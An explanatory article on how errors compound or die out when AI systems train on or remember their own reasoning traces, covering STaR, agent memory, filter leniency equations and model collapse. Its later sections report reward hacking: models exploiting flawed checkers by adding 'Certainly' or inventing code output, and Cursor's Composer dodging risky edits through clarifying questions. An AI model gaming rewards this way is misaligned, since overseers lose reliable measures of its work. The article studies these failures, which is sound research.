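# How errors propagate when AI systems learn from their own past reasoning

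## What it means for a system to learn from its own reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Most current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. When a model works as an agent, meaning that a program lets it take actions such as running code or searching files, it also leaves a log of what it did. This record of steps and actions is called a reasoning trace. Since about 2022, developers have used traces to teach models. They train a model on its own successful traces, show it old traces as examples when a similar task comes up, or have it summarize them as written advice. A system that learns this way can improve without anyone writing new solutions for it, but it can also learn the mistakes in its traces.

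The procedure is a loop. The model attempts a batch of tasks and writes a reasoning trace for each. A filter then selects which traces to keep. The filter may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, a person, a vote among several attempts, or the model itself. The system stores the kept traces or trains on them. The changed system then attempts more tasks, and its new traces go through the filter. A mistake can reach the next round only if it passes the filter, and many filters check only the final answer.

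### STaR, the founding example

The loop took its best-known early form in the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). At the time, a developer who wanted a model to reason in steps could pay people to write thousands of worked solutions, which was expensive. Putting a handful of worked solutions into the prompt cost almost nothing, but the model then usually did worse than one trained on a large set of bare answers. STaR used the handful to manufacture the thousands. It needed a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten questions for which someone had written a rationale, a line of reasoning that leads to one answer. The rest is mechanical:

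1. Show the model the ten examples followed by a new question, and let it write a rationale and an answer. Do this for every question in the set.
2. Compare each answer with the answer key. Keep the question, rationale and answer where they match, and throw the others away.
3. Fine-tune the model on what remains. That is, continue its training on this smaller set, so that its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) shift toward producing such rationales.
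4. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Self-training means updating a model's weights on outputs the model produced itself. STaR is a form of self-training in which every round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model, *M*. If *M*ₙ₋₁ is the model after *n* − 1 rounds and *D*ₙ is the set of its rationales that reached the right answer, then *M*ₙ = train(*M*, *D*ₙ). Zelikman and colleagues restarted from *M* to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and performs worse on new ones. Restarting also means that only text passes from one round to the next, so a bad habit that *M*ₙ₋₁ picked up in training carries over to *M*ₙ only if it appears in rationales that end in right answers.

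STaR's main result is on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions with five options each. GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, answered 36.6% of them correctly when given only the ten worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. The STaR score was within half a point of that of a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the answers. It included an added step in which GPT-J saw the correct answer to each question it had missed and wrote a rationale toward it. Without that step, the score was 68.8%.

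These scores are now outdated, but a smaller experiment in the same paper still shows how the rounds build on each other. The model had to add two long numbers. Without the supplement, it generally stayed poor at adding *n*-digit numbers until it had become good at adding numbers with *n* − 1 digits. Training on its successes from one round enabled it to solve harder problems in the next.

Zelikman and colleagues also describe STaR as an approximate form of reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards to make rewarded outputs more likely. Here the reward is 1 if the model's answer *ŷ* equals the key *y*, and 0 otherwise. The update sums the gradients of log *p*(*ŷ*, *r* | *x*), the log-probability of the rationale *r* and the answer together given the question *x*, each multiplied by its reward. A rationale therefore contributes to the update only if its answer is right, in which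 case its unsound steps are reinforced along with its sound ones. The method assumes that rationales with right answers are better than the others, which is plausible on average, but the paper's appendix documents cases where it is false.

### What the loop has become

Some of STaR's descendants stay close to the original. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model at the security company CrowdStrike to decide whether alerts from Windows computers are malicious or benign. Human labels on 388,336 training alerts served as the filter. With a machine-optimised prompt and no self-training, the model judged 72.0% of validation alerts correctly. Accuracy fell below 72.0% during the first several rounds of self-training, then climbed to 81.7% by the 25th. Reinforcement learning against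 the same labels raised it to 87.7%. The finished system scored 82.6% on test alerts from a later week.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a team that trained a model on bare answers from ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Bare answers take less compute to train on than reasoning traces, but the model solved none of nine inputs from five puzzles in its own training data. The team switched to traces that the unmodified base model had written. That model had solved 959 of 1,076 training inputs, and for each solved input the team kept the shortest correct trace that survived its filtering.

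Larger developers include this loop in longer training pipelines. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model of images and text for agents in the physical world. The method samples four traces per question from a version of the model that has been through reinforcement learning, favours questions on which the retained traces agree, and then retrains from the clean pretraining checkpoint, much as STaR did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training more than ten specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own traces and learns, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), to match the probabilities that the specialists assign. During the reinforcement learning, rules or tests supply the reward for tasks with checkable results. For other tasks, the model being trained also scores traces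 against written rubrics, supported by only a small set of human annotations, so it does much of the filtering that STaR did with an external answer key.

### Three routes from a past trace to a future answer

An old trace can affect a new task through training, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, now trains its coding model, Composer, on live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the model and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs the updated model through test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. A mistake that enters through the weights can affect any later task, and nobody can look it up and delete it because it isn't stored as a separate entry.

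A system can also learn without changing its weights by using episodic memory, a store of past tasks and their outcomes. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, the documentation for an Amazon cloud service for people who build agents, describes a working version. The service detects when a task has ended and records the situation, the user's intent and an assessment of how the task went. When a new task begins, the agent can search for the episodes closest to it in meaning and read them before it acts. These episodes then serve as examples, like the ten worked examples in STaR. A faulty record affects only the tasks for which it is retrieved, and a person who finds it can delete it. Even these records are partly interpretation, because the service stores short summaries of events instead of the raw log.

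The remaining route is consolidation, in which stored episodes are rewritten into general lessons, rules or skills. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a current product that does this. A "dream" is a background job in which the company's model Claude reads an agent's memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries and adds new insights. The job never modifies the old store, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it.

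*From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), formally defines this step as an operator that takes a batch of similar traces and extracts a set of rules far shorter than the traces combined. Lessons are useful because they are short, since a brief rule can apply to tasks that don't closely resemble any of the originals. But shortening the traces means discarding detail, which may include the circumstances in which the rule held.

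### A running example: the database agent

A company's employees might ask an agent about sales records in plain English. The agent translates each question into SQL, the standard language for databases, runs the query and reports the result. It saves the question with the query. When a similar question arrives, it retrieves the old pair and adapts it.

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent already in use that covers 70,000 datasets and offers to save corrections and discoveries for next time. In one case, the agent could not filter for a particular experiment until its memory held the exact text string to match. Xu, Suresh and Tang also warn that a bad join (the operation that matches rows of one table with rows of another) or an unhandled empty value can "silently invalidate results".

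*Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent of this kind, built at the bank JPMorganChase, on BIRD, a public collection of database questions with known correct queries. With an empty memory, the agent answered 35.1% of the questions correctly. It then worked through them with feedback and stored its successful question-query pairs. When it tried the same questions again without feedback, it scored 77.4%. Adding lessons distilled from those sessions to the stored pairs reduced the score to 64.5%. In a second version of the agent, which chose for itself what to look up, the lessons helped a little, raising the score from 76.9% to 79.1%. These scores reflect recall more than skill, because a stored pair is close to a ready-made answer when the question repeats. Still, the sessions were the same with and without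 the lessons, and the first agent scored nearly 13 points lower with them.

Systems differ in who or what approves a pair for storage. In that experiment, a second language model with the correct query stood in for a human expert. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* documents a commercial product that reuses verified pairs. Snowflake's *Verified query suggestions (Preview)* (2025) describes an added monitor that picks candidates from incoming requests, for which the customer writes the verified query. *MEM-SQL* (2026) describes a research system that builds its memory from a database's verified history and freezes it throughout evaluation.

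Some agents keep writing to their memory during everyday use. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes each of such an agent's memories as a triple (*q*, *a*, *Q*), where *q* is the question, *a* is the agent's response, and *Q* is a stored score for how good the response was. The score can come from an answer key on a benchmark, but in deployment there is usually no key when the agent writes the memory, so in practice the agent or a closely related model grades the response.

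### Four kinds of error

Suppose an employee asks for last quarter's revenue by region, and the agent joins the orders table to the shipments table to find each order's destination. Any order shipped in two parcels now appears twice, so the query counts its price twice. The query runs without an error and the totals look plausible. An answer key would catch the mistake. Without one, the agent may well store the question and query in memory, and it can then reuse the faulty join next week when someone asks about average order size.

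Now suppose every order in that quarter happened to ship in a single parcel. The same query returns the correct totals, which match the answer key, so the agent stores an unsound rationale, one whose reasoning is faulty although its final answer is correct. Such traces get past real filters. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes an AI agent that reread 1,144 puzzle traces that had already passed the answer check and removed 16 of them, seven for contradictions, one for asserting a rule without justification, and the rest for drifting off the task or dithering. The 1.4% removal rate is low, but it counts only the problems another language model noticed.

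An agent can draw a faulty lesson from a case it handled correctly. For example, the finance department asks for net income from sales, and the agent rightly leaves out refunded orders. It then saves a rule to always exclude refunded orders. When the warehouse manager asks how many parcels the staff packed in May, the rule makes the count too low. Rechecking the original case would not reveal the error, which is that the rule is too broad.

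Khanna and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to write the instructions for their alert classifier. It produced hard numerical cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign whenever its prevalence reached 70. The team judged these rules brittle and added a penalty for rigidity. But the rigid instructions had scored 87.5% on validation data, against 72.0% for their replacement, so a filter based on accuracy alone would have kept the rigid ones. Xu and colleagues also found that rigid instructions often misled their data agent, because questions with the same general form differed in their details.

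Other questions have no answer key. A manager asks the database agent whether a dip in sales deserves an investigation. Either reply may be defensible on a given day, but an agent that attributes every dip to the season is making a one-sided error, which shows only in the proportion of its answers over many cases. Composer developed a similar bias. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but Jackson and colleagues explain that nothing in the reward counteracted this tendency, so the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor's staff spotted the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function.

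## When errors grow, level off or die out

Errors can grow when an AI system learns from its own past reasoning, but they don't always. The outcome depends mainly on how many wrong traces the filter lets through and how strongly the stored traces influence the system afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) named the growth of errors "error avalanching", in which small mistakes enter the training data, the next model amplifies them, and performance collapses within a few rounds.

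### What compounding means

The wrong-entry share, *c*, is the fraction of stored and trusted entries that are wrong. Errors compound if reading those entries makes the agent fail more often, so that *c* settles higher than it would if the agent never read its memory. Snowballing is a much stronger claim, that *c* keeps rising until nearly every entry is wrong. Errors can compound and still level off, just as a microphone near its loudspeaker can add some echo without howling.

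Asadolahi and colleagues describe the loop with two equations, for an agent whose weights stay fixed and which learns only through its memory. The first gives the agent's error rate on new tasks:

*e* = *e*₀ + κ*c*

Here *e*₀ is the error rate when the memory holds no wrong entries, and κ measures how strongly memory steers behaviour. An agent that ignored its memory would have κ = 0. The second equation describes the filter. Of all attempts, a fraction *e* are wrong, and the filter accepts these with probability ℓ, its leniency. The remaining 1 − *e* are right, and the filter accepts these with probability *s*, its sensitivity. The wrong share of what gets through is therefore

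*c* = ℓ*e* / (ℓ*e* + *s*(1 − *e*))

A higher *c* raises *e*, and a higher *e* raises *c*.

### The numbers for a database agent

Asadolahi and colleagues measured all four constants on an agent answering the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, the database benchmark. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, wrote a query, graded its own work and stored the result with the grade. The researchers checked the grades against reference queries that the agent never saw. The agent had approved 90% of its right queries (*s* = 0.90) and 76% of its wrong ones (ℓ = 0.76; models tend to miss mistakes of the kind they have just made). It failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved episodes was a wrong one it had approved (*e*₀ = 0.32), and on 61% when all of them were. A straight line fitted through the data has a slope of κ = 0.38.

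With an empty memory, the agent fails 32% of the time, and after filtering, the share of wrong entries, *c*, is 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.612), or about 0.28. Without feedback, *c* would stay at 0.28, but feedback raises the error rate to 0.43, which raises *c* to 0.39. Over the next two rounds *c* rises to 0.43 and then 0.44, and it settles near 0.45, with the agent failing on 49% of tasks. Asadolahi and colleagues observed a share of 0.42 in the real memory.

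Changing only the leniency gives these resting levels:

| Leniency ℓ | *c* without feedback | *c* with feedback | Error rate *e* with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.76 (measured) | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

At ℓ = 0.90 the filter is useless because it accepts right and wrong queries equally often, and the measured grader does only slightly better. A stricter filter admits fewer wrong entries, which also reduces the effect of feedback. Feedback adds 16 percentage points to *c* at the measured leniency but only 2 at ℓ = 0.20. At ℓ = 0 the agent still fails on about a third of its tasks, but it never stores a failure as a success.

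### The condition for stability

Suppose someone slips a few extra wrong entries into a memory that has settled, raising *c* by a small amount Δ. One round later the increase is *g*Δ, where

*g* = κℓ*s* / (*s* + *e*(ℓ − *s*))²

The resting level is stable if *g* is below 1, because the disturbance then shrinks each round. With the measured values, *g* is about 0.38. The original errors, the errors they cause, the errors those cause and so on add up to 1 + 0.38 + 0.38² + …, or about 1.6 times the original amount, which is also the ratio of 0.45 to 0.28.

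Total collapse, in which the wrong-entry share reaches 1 and stays there, is possible only if an agent that reads nothing but wrong entries fails every task. This requires *e*₀ + κ to be at least 1. Below that threshold, the equations have exactly one resting level, and the share approaches it from any starting point. The database agent would need a κ of 0.68 to collapse, well above the measured 0.38. At κ = 0.6 it would avoid collapse, but its wrong-entry share would still settle near 0.72.

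When Asadolahi and colleagues recomputed the relationship for different numbers of retrieved episodes, κ rose from 0.15 with one episode to 0.44 with eight, while *e*₀ fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Reading more episodes helps when the memory is clean but does more harm when it contains errors. These figures are estimates of the results for other settings, because the team reused answers the agent had written after reading four episodes.

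### What the model leaves out

The straight line is an approximation. It predicts a 70% failure rate when every retrieved entry is wrong, but the measured rate was 61%. The model also treats ℓ and *s* as constants, although a mistake copied from a trusted entry may get past the grader more easily than a fresh one. Using a single average for *c* hides clusters of errors. For example, a faulty join can corrupt the answer to every question about shipments while the memory as a whole appears mostly correct. The equations also assume that each round's new entries alone determine the share, but this agent never deletes anything, so its old entries would slow the approach to the resting level.

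The close match between 0.45 and 0.42 is also weaker evidence of compounding than it seems. Asadolahi and colleagues ran a version of the agent with no memory, and it failed on 47.6% of the questions, slightly more than the 46.0% for the agent with memory. Applying the same filter to the 47.6% rate gives a wrong-entry share of 0.43, so an agent that never read its memory would have filled it with about as many wrong entries as the real one did. The 0.28 baseline depends on the 32% failure rate for questions with clean retrieved episodes, and those questions may be easier. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this and found a positive slope within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, but three levels is a coarse control.

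The evidence that wrong entries do harm is better. Another version of the agent lowered the stored grade of suspicious episodes, such as those whose query crashed, returned nothing, or filtered on a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong. Average accuracy over two runs rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, with a clear gain in each run. So κ is probably above zero, but it remains uncertain how much the loop raised the share of wrong entries.

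### Why training can drive errors out

An agent with fixed weights keeps making new errors, so a filter that lets some of them through can never bring the share of wrong entries in its memory to zero. Training can reduce the rate of new errors. Suppose a model trains on its filtered traces until its answers to a question are wrong exactly as often as the traces it kept. Each round then multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by ℓ/*s*. With the database agent's lenient grader, this ratio is 0.84, and an error rate of 50% would fall to about 16% in ten rounds. Under these assumptions, training would slowly eliminate the errors, even though the same grader leaves a fixed-weight agent's memory almost half wrong.

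Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar rule for reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each question several times and the update favours attempts that score above the group's average. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, then

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)², with *J* = *s* − ℓ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Only *J* can change the sign. Errors die out if the filter accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, persist if it accepts both equally often, and take over if it prefers wrong ones. Rad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python, and it switched from improving to deteriorating around *J* = 0. The rule has one exception. A model that never produces a right answer gives the filter nothing to favour.

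Moderate noise in the filter lowers test scores only slightly in practice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when the filter wrongly accepted 5% of failures and wrongly rejected 5% of successes, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%.

Real filters tend to repeat the same mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit, whereas everything above assumes that the mistakes are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and planted flaws in the checker. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was earning a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models put that word in front of mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy also levelled off. When it accepted anything containing "python", the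 models wrote code and made up its output, and their accuracy collapsed to near zero.

A checker's average leniency at the start doesn't predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it covered only one side of the right answer, the results got worse. Using a perfect checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the stalls, but fixing the collapse required using one at every second step.

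Naturally occurring flaws may be less dangerous. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a much larger set. The original tests accepted many wrong programs, but over 400 training steps their share stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. In the main experiment, the model trained on the larger test set finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. Wrong programs probably didn't spread because each gap in the tests applied to only one task, whereas "python" worked on every sum. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models trained for longer might find more gaps to exploit.

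A filter can also leave some errors in place permanently. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors into those a checker can detect and those it can't. Correction drives the detectable errors to zero, while the undetectable ones level off. They settle below their starting level only if fixing detectable errors happens to fix some undetectable ones too. Training on the accepted answers reinforces the undetectable errors and can make them more frequent again.

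### Where errors do snowball

Errors snowball most clearly when a model has no answer key and has to label harder problems each round. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that extend themselves from *n*-digit problems to *n* + 1 digits. The models tolerate some wrong labels, but beyond a certain point their accuracy crashes. Each round brings harder problems as well as inherited errors, so *e*₀ itself keeps rising.

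Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tried to avoid this by having small models solve the parts of a hard problem and joining the answers into a label for the whole. In one task, models had to find a route through a chain of rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended up averaging 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% ended up averaging 19.4% on the same chains. One wrong turn makes the whole route wrong, so if errors in each room were independent, a 13-room route would be right about 92% of the time for the stronger starting model and 5% for the weaker one.

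In an addition experiment, Shin and colleagues produced labels by splitting long numbers into blocks, adding each pair of blocks and writing the sums side by side. This fails whenever a carry crosses between blocks. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33105 instead of 3405. The model trained on these labels improved at first and then deteriorated. When the researchers discarded every example with such a carry, the model kept improving and even solved new sums that contained these carries. But filtering can't supply examples that the method never produces. In a task about finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the joined labels never covered a run longer than the longest one in either part. Accuracy fell to almost zero for runs three symbols longer, with or without the filter.

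### Training on unfiltered text

Much of the belief that errors inevitably compound comes from work on model collapse, in which models train on unfiltered text from earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea famous. It defines early collapse as losing the rare parts of the original data, and late collapse as ending up with something that barely resembles that data. Sampling alone is enough to start the process. If a phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each of a million samples, there is about a 37% chance that it appears in none of them. In that case, a model trained only on those samples cannot recover the phrase.

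Researchers fine-tuned successive generations of a 125-million-parameter language model, each on the output of the one before. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34 after training on the real text and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding new synthetic data to all the earlier data, including the real data. They calculated the squared error exactly for a simple linear model. If *A* is the squared error after the first round, replacing the data gives *nA* after *n* rounds. Accumulating data gives *A*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *A* × π²/6, or about 1.64*A*. The error stays bounded because round *i* contributes only 1/*i*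 of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only *A*/*i*² to the squared error.

Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters gave the same result. Test error rose when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Making the synthetic dataset larger each round without keeping the real data only slowed the rise in error. For a model that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated.

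*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites researchers who argue that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and that accumulation only delays it. Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had increased, while another disagreed because the error had levelled off. Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation paper, so he isn't neutral, but the example is fair. It also shows why compounding and snowballing need separate names.

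These experiments mostly used small models, so they did not settle whether more capable ones could improve by training on their own writing. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens, with no prompt or from a short snippet of its original training text, and then trained on them. Average scores on six benchmarks never rose above the starting point. When the models wrote with no prompt, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger model's from 65.3 to 63.6.

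Keeping only text that the model itself scored as low, medium or high in perplexity didn't produce a gain either. Training the smaller model on a billion tokens of real text raised its average to 60.6, so the training settings weren't at fault. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive recursion, and that reported successes come from how people designed the data pipeline. The lack of any gain is convincing for these two model sizes. But "collapse" is a strong word for a loss of one or two points over three rounds, and the experiment can't show where the decline would have ended.

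### Why filtered reasoning traces are different

A model that writes freely and trains on the result gets no new information about what is right. In the feedback model, ℓ and *s* are both 1, since everything gets through. An answer key or a set of tests adds information because it can show which of the model's attempts succeeded, even if the model wrote every word of them. The questions also come from outside, so a rare type of question stays in the set even after a round in which the model fails it. STaR also restarted from the original model each round.

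*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that retraining on verified synthetic data improves a model at first, but that in the long run the model converges on the verifier's knowledge. The verifier therefore limits how far the model can improve, and if the verifier is biased, the model acquires the same bias.

Filtering doesn't preserve variety either. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a good filter eliminates wrong answers, but the correct solution that was most common at the start also eventually displaces the other correct ones. That solution may not be sound. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if a reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. An answer key has zero leniency toward wrong answers, but among traces with the right answer it accepts sound and unsound reasoning equally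 often (*s* = ℓ), so it doesn't reduce the unsound share.

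## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Filtering rationales by their final answers can't separate sound reasoning from unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. It still raises the proportion of sound rationales, because unsound ones lead to wrong answers more often and are filtered out. This increase is smaller when unsound reasoning often reaches the right answer anyway.

Faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer in many ways. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faults behind a small mathematics model's right answers into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, the error doesn't affect the final answer, as when the model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but needs only the absolute value. The most common fault was using an operation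 without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. In a "miracle step", the model writes confused working and then states the correct result without deriving it.

### How much gets through

Suppose a fraction *f* of a model's attempts reason soundly. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α, which may be below 1 because a model can reason well and still miscopy its result. Unsound attempts reach it with probability β. The key then keeps *f*α sound rationales per attempt and (1 − *f*)β unsound ones, so the sound share of what it keeps is

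*f*α / (*f*α + (1 − *f*)β)

If 40% of attempts are sound and 95% of those are right, the result depends only on β:

| How often unsound attempts are right (β) | Attempts with a right answer | Sound share of kept rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (open-ended answer) | 39% | 97% |
| 20% (blind guess among five options) | 50% | 76% |
| 30% (five options, with simple cues) | 56% | 68% |
| 50% (yes or no) | 68% | 56% |

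From the top of the table to the bottom, the model's score rises while the quality of its next training set falls. A good score on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that the kept rationales are worth learning from.

### What Zelikman and colleagues saw

Zelikman and colleagues note that random guessing gets 20% of the five-option questions in CommonsenseQA right, and that simple cues, such as similarity in meaning, raise this to about 30% without any reasoning. Their appendix collects rationales that they considered faulty even though every final answer was correct. In one question, a singer's foot catches on a wire, and the model must choose what small thing he had. According to the rationale, the answer must be something that would make the singer stumble, he would stumble because his foot was caught, and therefore the answer is "stumble". This is circular because the first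 sentence already assumes the answer. In another rationale, the reason given for a small dog barking up a tree is the true but irrelevant fact that squirrels are not small dogs.

Developers who want more training data can sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Zelikman and colleagues found that this consistently produced worse models. It made right answers after wrong reasoning much more likely, and on addition problems the written working drifted into nonsense and the model stopped improving. Retrying can also fill the training set with lucky guesses on the questions the model understands least. A model that guesses blindly among five options has an 89% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries, and with two options the chance is 99.9%.

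In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 tasks, with up to ten tries per question. They kept the rationales that reached right answers and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on them. Compared with a model trained on answers alone, its accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher on all four mathematics datasets but lower on 11 of the 18 tasks. The tasks include classification, such as judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases, where it is easy to guess the right answer. But unsound rationales may not explain the losses, since Zhu and colleagues judged the rationales to be good in a brief check and link the losses to how easy the tasks were.

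Zelikman and colleagues wrote that yes-or-no decisions yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering them as an open problem.

### How common unsound rationales are

The values of β in the table come from guessing, but a flawed argument usually contains some correct work, which makes it much more likely than a guess to reach the right answer. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for right answers. The models answered 117 problems correctly, but the graders accepted the reasoning in only 58 of those solutions. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

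Every solution with sound reasoning had a right answer, so 88 solutions were unsound, and 59 of those had right answers. This gives an estimate of 67% for β, which means that checking answers rejected fewer unsound solutions than a coin toss would, even though a blind guess would rarely succeed on these problems. The graders were strict, though, and counted a solution as unsound if it relied on a pattern without proof, even if the pattern was real.

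Newer models, judged by a more forgiving standard, did much better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In 22 of those 24, the argument still held because the model had corrected the mistake, dropped that line of thought, made the mistake in a side remark, or made a calculation error that didn't change the result.

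The argument itself failed in only two cases. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered that it lowers the frequency, reasoning that the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency happens to fall as well, so the answer was correct.

Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error, whereas the graders of the competition problems did. On the physics questions, 24 of the 107 solutions with any false step (22%) still reached the right answer. If only a failed argument counts as unsound, this share, β, drops to about 2% (2 of 85). The same kind of filter can therefore appear to let through almost no unsound solutions or a large share of them, depending on the models and on what counts as an error. Even slips that don't change the answer deserve some attention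 in self-training, because a model that learns to write −5 for 5 will eventually face a question where the sign matters.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions by hand and found that the share of right answers reached through unsound reasoning rose as the problems got harder. Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. The unsound share of right answers ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. These figures overstate the usual rate because of how the questions were chosen, but they show that stronger models also reasoned unsoundly on some of the same questions.

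### Why repeated filtering should help

If unsound rationales fail more often than sound ones, repeated filtering should gradually remove them. The argument has three premises:

1. Sound attempts are right more often than unsound ones, so α is greater than β.
2. The model makes enough attempts at each question for the difference to show, and some of them are right and some wrong.
3. Training makes the model more likely to reason in ways that earned above-average rewards.

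Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem about the kind of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group. With *f*, α and β as above and σ as the spread of the rewards, the average advantage over the group is

(1 − *f*)(α − β)/σ for sound attempts, and −*f*(α − β)/σ for unsound ones.

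If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so each update shifts the model toward sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

The same logic applies to STaR-style filtering. If each new model reproduces the mix of reasoning in its training set, every round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by α/β. In the yes-or-no row of the table, this ratio is 1.9. The share of sound reasoning would rise from 40% to 56% after one round, 71% after two and 94% after five, so a filter that lets some unsound reasoning through would still work, but slowly.

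STaR provides a little evidence that training a model on its own rationales can improve its reasoning as well as its answers. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to compare rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher. The sample was small and the workers weren't experts, but the rationales improved even though the answer key gives no direct guidance when both answers are right.

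### Shortcuts that are always right in training

The weak point is the first premise, which is about an average. There are many kinds of unsound reasoning, and whether each one spreads or dies out depends on how often it reaches the right answer.

Suppose 40% of attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 95% of the time, 50% are guesses that succeed 20% of the time, and 10% use a shortcut that works on every training question. Unsound attempts as a whole succeed one time in three, much less often than sound ones. After three rounds of filtering for correct answers, the guesses have almost vanished and the sound share has risen to 77%, but the shortcut's share has also grown, from 10% to 22%. Because the shortcut succeeds more often in training than sound reasoning does, it keeps gaining and overtakes sound reasoning after 28 rounds.

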